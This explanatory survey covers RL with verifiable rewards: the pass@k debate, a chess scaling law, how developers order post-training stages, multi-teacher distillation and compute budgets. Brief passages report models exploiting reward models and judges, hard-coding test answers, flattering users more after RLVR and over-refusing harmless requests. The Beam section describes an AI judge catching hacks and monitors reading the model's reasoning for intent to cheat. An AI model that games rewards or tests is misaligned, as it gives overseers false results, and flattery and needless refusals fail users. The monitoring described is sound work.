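Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises scores on maths and coding tests, but researchers disagree about why. Some think the base model can already solve the problems, though rarely, and that training makes its successful answers common. Others think training gives the model abilities it didn't have. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers should spend more on pretraining if reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, and more on reinforcement learning if it can discover new ones.

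Researchers usually test the two views with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has, it should raise pass@1, but the base model should catch up when k is large. If it adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead at every k that is practical to test.

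A trained model can even fall behind its base model when both are given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 60% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 30%. With 14 or more attempts per problem, however, the base model scores higher, and with 64 it scores 96% compared with the trained model's 50%. The trained model is better for a user who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

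### Base models catch up at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and questions about images. For maths, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. The six maths benchmarks ranged from school problems to AIME 2024, and k, the number of answers sampled per problem, went up to 128 or 1,024.

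The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two models from stronger training recipes led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at first, but their base models also overtook them. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

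Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tracked both measures during training.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

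At 128 problems per step, 450 steps are about 29 passes through the training set. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, so overfitting may explain some of the later fall in pass@256. The first 150 steps are better evidence for the first view, because pass@1 more than doubled while pass@256 hardly changed.

Five other algorithms gave similar results. Trained models also give less varied answers, so the researchers raised one model's temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's. This recovered only part of the loss. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to imitate reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, presumably because the traces contained ways of solving problems that the base model lacked.

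Two reports from November 2026 show that the dispute continues. *What Broke & Why* concludes that reinforcement learning lets a model solve "essentially no problems" that the base model couldn't. In its test with Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. That fall is weak evidence by itself, since it could reflect a single problem (20 solved out of 30, then 19).

*AuXSpec* (2026) found the opposite with a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what a program must do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the earlier model never solved, and missed only one that the earlier model did solve. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few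 problems left to solve.

### Lucky guesses

A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which inflates pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading a model's reasoning on problems it solved less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 such school math problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning at least once. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, it had valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The trained model did no better on either set. The base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer has to pass every test.

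In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by the DAPO method. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each piece of reasoning several times, and checked some of its judgments on the hardest problems by hand.

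The base model caught up again on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of rollouts contain sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10%. In a large group, GRPO then gives sound rollouts an average advantage of 1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. The argument fails where a faulty shortcut leads to the right answer more often than sound reasoning does. It is also compatible with both views, since training would make sound reasoning more common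 even if the base model could already reason soundly. The evidence for a new ability is the lead that remains at k = 1,024, which depends on the judgement of a small model.

### Longer training and more rollouts

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models had not trained long enough. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on a mixture of maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions with constraints. It periodically replaced the reference policy with a newer one, so the KL penalty didn't hold the model close to its starting point. ProRL reported that long training widened the range of problems the model could solve, especially where the starting model had been weak. According to Wen and colleagues, it also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

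ProRL's gains stopped after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point with 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16, and the maths scores started rising again, whereas further training with 16 rollouts lowered them. Training can only reward answers the model samples, and more rollouts make it more likely that a rare correct answer is among them.

More rollouts may also prevent the loss of coverage. When training raises the probability of one correct answer, unsampled correct answers can become less likely. Liu and colleagues show that this effect shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. In a simulation with 10,000 correct choices among 128,000, no correct choice lost probability when the number of samples was large enough. But the simulation treats each answer as a single token, and real problems have far too many possible answers to sample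 so thoroughly. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of rollouts from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved but stayed below the base model's.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes the same limit as a threshold. In its controlled experiments, a model learned a new action once it had sampled enough groups in which that action succeeded. Researchers can calculate this number of groups before training, and it held across several model sizes, learning rates and variants of GRPO. The base model's success rate therefore determines what the model can learn at first from reinforcement learning, even if training later takes it well beyond where it started.

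### Combining skills

Yuan and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, that new abilities may come from combining old ones. They taught a model functions that rearrange or change strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to do this for pairs of functions it had not practised, and then for longer chains.

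If reinforcement learning teaches a model how to combine functions, success on short chains can enable it to complete longer ones that the base model almost never would. The model still needs to know the individual functions already. Yuan and colleagues count combining them as a new skill, but someone who looks only at the individual steps could say that pretraining had supplied everything.

### Random rewards

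Some gains depend little on whether the reward is correct. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained models on maths problems but rewarded their answers at random. Qwen2.5-Math models still achieved a large part of the gain they made with correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing.

This is puzzling because the effect of a reward unrelated to the answer should cancel out on average, as that of the baseline b does. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, which limits how far each update can change a token's probability. With random rewards, these limits favour answers the model is already likely to give. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which works well for it, and training made it do so more often. The other models' usual ways of reasoning did not help them in the same way.

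*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. The result is also a reason for caution about much of the research on both sides, which relies heavily on Qwen2.5 models. A higher score in one of these models doesn't show that it learned anything from correct answers unless the researchers also test a random reward or another model family.

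### Chess from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Researchers studying finished language models usually don't know what was in the pretraining data, and they can't afford to repeat pretraining many times. Shen and colleagues avoided both problems by training models on chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games from the website Lichess, using a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. They excluded every game that contained a position from the puzzles they would use later.

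Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to list several possible continuations before choosing a move. The models reason entirely in chess moves, without any words. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used GRPO on puzzles with one correct line of play, and gave a reward of 1 only if the model found every move. They ran it from 36 starting points, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters at different stages of pretraining. The results fit a simple law:

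R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is the pretraining loss, and C is the computing power used for reinforcement learning. When C equals C_ref, a fixed reference amount, the second term is zero and the score is f(L). The slope g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C, and it depends on the number of parameters N and of pretraining tokens T. If f(L) were 30% and g were 4 points, a model would score 30% at the reference amount and 26% with a tenth of it.

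A lower pretraining loss predicts a higher score after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation is between −0.93 and −0.99, and it is strongest after the most reinforcement learning. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens also adds roughly 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The number of parameters has a smaller effect.

The line can't rise forever, and the researchers present it as a local approximation. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough to approach a limit. Their estimated limits ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher limits.

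The best split of computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning depends on the budget. A small budget should go almost entirely to pretraining, because reinforcement learning gains little from a weak model. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. When the law is also used to choose the model size, the share rises from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is best to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model is best. The exact share matters little, because a range of splits around the best one gives almost the same score.

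These shares apply to pass@1. In the larger models, pass@16 barely changed during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly. Further pretraining often raised it more. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found in language models.

### Three ways in which training changed the moves

In chess, Shen and colleagues could also see how training changed the probability of every legal move. If reinforcement learning only sharpened the model's preferences, it would act like a lower temperature, raising each probability to some power and rescaling. Squaring 60%, 30% and 10%, for example, gives 78%, 20% and 2% after rescaling. The order stays the same, so a correct move that starts near the bottom cannot become the most likely.

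In a 50-million-parameter model, the power that best fitted the change after 750 steps was 1.35, which means some sharpening on average. But sharpening by this amount removed only 17% of the divergence between the two policies. The researchers then sorted the changes into several kinds, and the table shows the three main ones with invented probabilities as examples.

| Change | Example | Where it was common |
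|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a correct move that was already among the top three | Correct move rises from 40% to 70% | Easy puzzles |
| Bringing a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three | Correct move rises from 2% to 30% | Hard puzzles |
| Strengthening the favourite wrong move while the correct one stays outside the top three | Wrong move rises from 60% to 85% | Hard puzzles |

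In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. During reinforcement learning, the right move gradually became the most likely, though another wrong move kept a substantial share.

The mixture explains how pass@1 can rise while pass@16 doesn't. Correct moves become more likely on many puzzles, but on others the model's top choice is wrong and gains probability at the expense of alternatives that repeated sampling might have found. In their written reasoning, the models considered more and better candidate moves, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled with long lines of play.

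To see whether the law holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly maths text. They took 14 versions from different points in pretraining and gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths problems. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher final score, and versions pretrained on more tokens improved faster. This test measured only pass@1, so it supports the scaling law but not the account of how individual answers change.

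### Steering a few features

Du and colleagues looked for the effects of reinforcement learning in a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable idea or pattern. They trained one autoencoder on activity from the base model and 12 later versions, so that a given feature meant the same thing throughout training. Their "base model" was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training.

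Only about ten features changed much, nearly all in the last layers. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around formulas, while those that grew weaker responded more to the objects and units in a problem. The researchers then added the strengthened features to the original model's activations as it generated text, without changing its parameters.

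| Measure | Original model | Original model with added features | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Correct answer in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Required format, right or wrong | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues report that this recovers around 80% of the gain, but in the table it recovers all of it. However, most of the gain came from a small model learning, in a short run, to present its answers as the verifier required. The verifier gave no reward for a correct answer outside the required tags or box, and the original model usually left these out. The differences in the middle row are small enough to be chance.

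Training for 2,000 more steps had a larger effect, raising correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers also identified features involved in arithmetic. Removing these features from a trained model lowered its score on school maths from 35.8% to 24.2%, but adding them to the original model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain.

A simpler comparison, between prompting and reinforcement learning, better separates presentation from problem-solving. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's score on school maths from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On the harder problems of MATH-500, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. Prompting produced nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning on the easier problems, but only about a third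 of it on the harder ones.

### Disagreements about definitions

The dispute is partly about what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every model would write every possible solution given unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues accept this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic limit. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats pass@k as one practical measure of what a base model can reach, but warns against equating the two.

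The same finding can support either side, depending on the cutoff for saying that a model has an ability. Shen and colleagues call a correct move "nearly absent" if its probability is below 5%. But a move with a probability of 2% has a 73% chance of turning up within 64 attempts, so the model could already find it by Yue and colleagues' standard. Whether a new combination of familiar steps counts as a new ability also depends on the definition, so no experiment can settle it.

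The studies also use different baselines. For maths, Yue and colleagues compare models trained with reinforcement learning to base models, while the *AuXSpec* and chess studies compare them to fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may have hidden some abilities that reinforcement learning then restored.

Other disagreements are factual, such as whether the loss of coverage disappears with longer training and more rollouts, and how often a base model's rare correct answers come from sound reasoning. The results so far come from a few small models and differ between tasks.

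### From small models to the largest runs

The largest model in Yue and colleagues' maths tests had 32 billion parameters, and their own training run lasted 450 steps. Leading developers now do far more reinforcement learning, much of it on long tasks with tools. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger runs and repeated interaction with an environment might produce the new reasoning they didn't find.

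The chess law is the only one of these results that makes numerical predictions for larger models, and its errors grow quickly beyond the sizes it was fitted to. When Shen and colleagues fitted it without the 680-million-parameter models, which were more than three times as large as any of the others, its predictions for them were off by about 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points when they left out one of the smaller sizes. The best models of 2026 are thousands of times larger than any in the chess study. The finding that reinforcement learning should get a larger share of a larger budget may well hold for them, but the 28% figure should not be applied to them.

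In 2026, models also proved mathematical results that people had sought for decades. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models can't have memorised them from pretraining text. This rules out the crudest version of the first view, that a model can only repeat solutions it has read. It doesn't show which stage of training made the proofs possible, because a new proof can be a new combination of known steps. To find out, a developer would have to give the base model the same problems, tools and number of attempts.

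On very long problems, the two views become hard to tell apart. Suppose a proof needs 200 correct steps, and a base model gets each one right 95% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 28,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raised that rate to 99%, the model would succeed about once in seven. The base model could already do every step, but if each attempt takes hours, only the trained model is likely to finish the proof in practice.

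## How developers order the stages and divide the computing power

Developers have to decide how much reinforcement learning to do, and when, without being certain what it adds. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps: supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and PPO. Lambert thinks the structure of these recipes has changed more in the past year than in the previous three. The order of the stages depends mostly on what a model must be able to do before a stage can help, and on how easily the policy can exploit that stage's reward.

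### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read. For the finished R1, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek went back to the same base model and alternated imitation with reinforcement:

1. **Starter fine-tuning:** the base model imitated a few thousand readable worked solutions, some of them tidied-up output from R1-Zero.
2. **Reasoning RLVR:** verifiers scored maths, coding, science and logic problems, and a further reward encouraged the model to keep to one language.
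3. **Fine-tuning on filtered samples:** the model from step 2 wrote many solutions, and the researchers kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. They added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
4. **Mixed reinforcement learning:** verifiers again scored the reasoning tasks, while reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

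The starter examples come first because reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy already writes, and the examples give it a readable style to build on. Step 3 keeps the results of RLVR without some of its side effects, because the researchers could discard correct solutions that mixed languages. It also covers skills that no verifier had scored. The researchers used the reward models in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use led the policy to exploit them.

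### Olmo 3 and Mellum 2

The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, released in November 2025, in the same order as its earlier Tülu 3: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning. The last stage uses verifiers for maths, code and instructions with constraints, and a model judge for open-ended chat. For DPO, the preferred answers come from a much stronger model than the rejected ones. The developers found that training on this contrast still improved a model that no longer gained from imitating the stronger model's answers.

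The institute published the model after every stage, so other researchers could trace side effects that ordinary benchmarks miss. Karouzos and colleagues found that fine-tuning narrowed the range of the model's answers more than any other stage did. Yang and colleagues found that, among the later stages, flattery rose most after RLVR.

Kojic and colleagues trained Mellum 2, JetBrains's coding model, with supervised fine-tuning and then RLVR, skipping preference training. They probably skipped it because tone matters less in a code editor than in a general assistant.

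Much of the ordering in Mellum 2's training happens within pretraining. The share of code rises from 23% in the first phase to 42% in the second and 59% in the third. Kojic and colleagues add curated data, including fine-tuning examples, only in the second phase because they consider it more effective once the learning rate has stopped rising. They use the best data in the third phase, as the learning rate falls to zero, when they consider the model most sensitive to data quality. Mellum 2 had therefore trained for trillions of tokens on data that included fine-tuning examples before the fine-tuning stage began.

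### What each stage of Rufus-Air changed

Amazon's Rufus-Air, a more general model, ends with RLHF because that stage's reward is the easiest to exploit. Chang and colleagues ordered the earlier stages by the same principle. They put the instruction-following stage before two agent stages, even though it uses an AI judge with a rubric while the agent stages use fixed rules and execution tests. Following instructions was close to what the model already did, so it had little opportunity to exploit the judge, and the team saw no serious reward hacking in that stage.

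The stages also run from basic skills to advanced ones. On this model, instruction-following training improved scores more when it started from the reasoning-trained model than from the fine-tuned one. Later stages can still undo earlier gains, because every stage updates the same parameters. The table shows each score before and after the stage that targeted it, and in the finished model.

| Test | Stage that targeted it | Before | After | Finished model |
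|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Reasoning | 68.2 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | Reasoning | 90.0 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | Coding | 68.6 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Instructions with constraints (IFEval) | Instruction following | 90.5 | 94.5 | 95.4 |
| Instructions over several turns (Multi-challenge) | Instruction following | 31.1 | 55.8 | 65.8 |
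| Simulated shop service (Tau2-Retail) | General agent | 74.0 | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | Coding agent | 65.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Work in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Coding agent | 38.8 | 40.2 | 42.7 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | Search agent | 34.2 | 37.2 | 37.1 |
| Hard search questions (Seal-0) | Search agent | 48.6 | 54.0 | 51.4 |

Most gains lasted through the later stages. The Multi-challenge score rose another 10 points during stages with other aims, but the small gain on SWE-bench Verified had disappeared by the end. The AIME 2026 score fell during the reasoning stage by less than one problem in 30. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full controlled comparisons, so the table doesn't show that another order would have done worse.

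Rufus-Air's high maths score before any reinforcement learning comes from its fine-tuning data. Chang and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a way to build ability rather than a warm-up, and used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. Several of the datasets contain reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and similar models. By imitating these traces, Rufus-Air picked up some of the abilities that other companies' models had gained through reinforcement learning, before its own reinforcement learning began.

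### One run, many branches or separate specialists

Other developers avoid a long chain of stages. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's progress partly to "a large, unified RL run". The coding part covered hundreds of thousands of long tasks, and in many of them an AI grader judged the model's approach as well as whether its code passed the tests.

Development can also branch. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model from the open research project Marin. The team post-trained more than 100 versions. The released version descends from a network of 14 models connected by 15 links, where each link represents fine-tuning, RLVR, a form of preference training or model merging. Most of these models got worse on at least some benchmarks, even though each generation improved overall.

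In 2026, developers typically train several specialist models separately and then combine them. According to Lambert, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the method they now use, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which is also used in DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models. The developer first fine-tunes one model, then trains copies of it to specialise in areas such as maths or coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single student model then learns from all the specialists.

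Different teams can work on the specialists at the same time, and a change to the coding specialist can't damage the maths one. However, this approach requires an extra stage, in which a student model has to learn the skills of all the specialists.

### How the teachers score a student

In MOPD the student writes the answers, as in reinforcement learning. The teacher for that kind of prompt reads each answer and calculates the probability it would have given to every token the student chose. In a simple version, each token's advantage is

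A_t = log teacher(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log student(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

It is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did, and negative when the teacher gives it a lower one. Suppose the student has generated "12 pens are 4 sets of 3, so they cost £" and must choose the next token.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
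|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.69 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the student writes "6", the large penalty falls on that token. The correct reasoning before it gets an advantage near zero, provided the teacher would have written much the same. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same negative advantage. This kind of distillation scores each token, as supervised fine-tuning does, but on text the student wrote, including its mistakes. Training on a model's own answers also limited forgetting in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues.

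The advantage in the table, averaged over the student's choices, is −1.37. The KL divergence of the student from the teacher at that position is therefore 1.37 nats, and training on these advantages brings the student closer to the teacher. A single sampled token gives a noisy estimate of this divergence, from −0.67 to 3.69 nats here. The program can calculate the exact value instead if it has the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary.

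Storing all those probabilities for long answers takes a lot of memory. For V4, DeepSeek instead stores the output of the teacher's last layer and rebuilds the full set of scores from it when needed, according to a DeepSeek passage quoted on VESSL AI's blog. For a model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and 5,120 numbers in that last layer, this requires storing about a thirtieth as much data.

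The student is trained to match its teachers, so it picks up their faults as well as their skills. If the maths specialist learned to hard-code test answers, the student scores well for doing the same. Distillation saves computing power because no verifier has to run, but developers therefore have to check for such faults while they train the specialists.

### Beam's two experts

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection trained Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active at a time. After pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens, Reflection ran two rounds of mid-training. The first taught the model skills it would need later for reinforcement learning, such as using a terminal and breaking a problem into parts. In that round, 10% of the text came from the pretraining data to help the model retain what it had already learned.

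The second round extended the length of text Beam could handle to a million tokens. Training on long documents often improved long-text scores but lowered others, so Reflection settled on a compromise of 50% natural long documents, 15% synthetic long-text tasks and 35% material from the earlier stages.

Reflection then trained an agentic expert and an alignment expert, each with short fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and combined them by MOPD. Fine-tuning could be short because the model had already learned in mid-training much of what Rufus-Air learned from its nine million examples.

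The agentic expert's training provides some evidence that learning one skill need not erode others. From 26% to 52% of the way through its reinforcement learning, the expert trained only on maths, science and competitive programming, and from 52% to 65% only on software engineering. Scores in the areas left out held steady both times. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, its score rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it had trained on any search tasks. The risk that each skill will overwrite the last is therefore not a strong reason to train separate specialists, at least in a run as large and varied as this one.

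A better reason is that the rewards conflict. The agentic expert earns reward for completing tasks, whereas the alignment expert has to refuse harmful tasks without refusing harmless ones. In Reflection's own tests, the combined model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Replacing a 100-billion-parameter alignment teacher with a 501-billion-parameter one, under the same safety training, cut unnecessary refusals by 48.7%.

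Reward hacking remained a problem throughout the run. In software and terminal tasks, an AI judge examined every solution that passed the tests, and any it classified as a hack earned no more than a failed attempt of the same length. Reflection updated the judge's rubric as the model found new tricks. Reflection also monitored the model's reasoning for signs of intent to cheat, but did not penalise the reasoning.

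### Reinforcement learning overtakes pretraining

Lambert compares how many GPU-hours three developers used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. A GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour.

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
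| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimated) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimated) |

The figures for Beam come from Reflection, which reported pretraining on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then using about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks of reinforcement learning. The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is less certain because Thinking Machines reported that pretraining took under three days but didn't report how many chips it used. Lambert assumed about 1,500. If the company pretrained on the same 2,048 chips it later used for nine days of reinforcement learning, the ratio would be about 3.

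Lambert also reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing power. In these estimates, pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are outside projections, and neither company has published such a breakdown.

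Pretraining could have used more computing power even as its share fell. If the companies' total computing power grew tenfold over the period, 7% of the new total would be slightly more than 67% of the old one. These percentages cover everything the companies run, including serving customers, so they aren't directly comparable with the ratios for single models.

### Why GPU-hours overstate the arithmetic

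GPU-hours include the time a chip spends waiting as well as calculating. Pretraining keeps chips fairly busy because it processes thousands of tokens in parallel. Sampling produces an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them. Handling many answers at once makes sampling more efficient, but Lambert notes that reinforcement learning spends much of its time sampling, so its share of the arithmetic is smaller than its share of GPU-hours.

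Training a network on one token takes about six operations per active parameter, so pretraining Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 143 trillion operations per active parameter. In reinforcement learning, each token takes about eight operations per active parameter, about two to generate it and six to train on it.

Reflection generated just over 100 million rollouts but doesn't give their average length. If they averaged 30,000 tokens, the total would be 24 trillion operations per active parameter, or 17% of the computing used in pretraining. For the total to reach 1.7 times pretraining, the rollouts would have to average about 300,000 tokens, more than the limit of about 256,000 that Reflection set for answers in its evaluations. This calculation leaves out the AI judges, discarded rollouts and the extra computing needed to attend to long texts, but these would have to be very large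 to make up the difference.

Measured the same way, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 1.6% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining. Even using the cautious figure for Beam, this percentage has grown about tenfold since 2022.

Long tasks cause much of the waiting. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but 2% took over an hour, and about one update in five included a rollout that had run for more than six hours. Waiting for the slowest rollout to finish would have made the run far slower, so Reflection sent the new parameters to the sampling machines after every update, and unfinished rollouts continued with them. One answer could therefore contain tokens from several versions of the policy, and the average token came from a version five updates old.

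Besides generating the policy's text and training it, developers use some of the computing power to run AI judges that score tasks without a verifier and monitors that read the model's reasoning, according to Lambert. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

### What scaling curves for reinforcement learning predict

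A developer about to spend millions of GPU-hours on reinforcement learning wants a forecast, as pretraining has had for years. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. Loss in pretraining falls along a power law, but a pass rate can't rise above 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

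R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after training with computing power C, and R_0 is the starting pass rate. A is the upper limit the curve approaches, C_mid is the computing power at which the pass rate is halfway from R_0 to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The recipe that improves fastest may not have the highest ceiling. Suppose two recipes start at 20%, both with B equal to 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway from 20% to that ceiling after 10,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 70% and takes 25,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

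| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 34% |
| 30,000 | 50% | 47% |
| 90,000 | 56% | 59% |
| No limit | 60% | 70% |

The slow recipe overtakes the fast one at 50,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who compared only their scores in short trials would pick the wrong one. Fitting the curve to the trials could reveal that the slow recipe has the higher ceiling. In the experiments, details such as how to average the loss and normalise the advantages mostly changed the speed, while some other choices changed the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half predicted the second half well.

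The forecast covers new problems of the kind the model trained on. It doesn't predict how much training on maths will improve web research, or whether the model will flatter users more. It predicts the pass rate for single attempts, which can rise while pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, falls. A developer also has to complete the early part of a run before fitting the curve, and the curve no longer applies if the recipe or dataset changes.

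Changes of that kind are normal in large runs. Reflection changed Beam's mixture of tasks five times and introduced harder software problems 83% of the way through the run. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Beam scored 35% shortly before that and 41% at the end. Reflection states that Beam's scores kept improving "with no sign of a plateau". This is good evidence that the run had not been wasteful, but little evidence of how far the scores were from their ceiling, because an S-shaped curve also climbs steadily through its middle section.

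These curves also don't show how to divide a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because they assume a fixed starting model. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, more pretraining raised both the starting score and the gain from each further unit of reinforcement learning. To decide on the split, a developer would have to fit curves to several base models, and few can afford to train them for that purpose.
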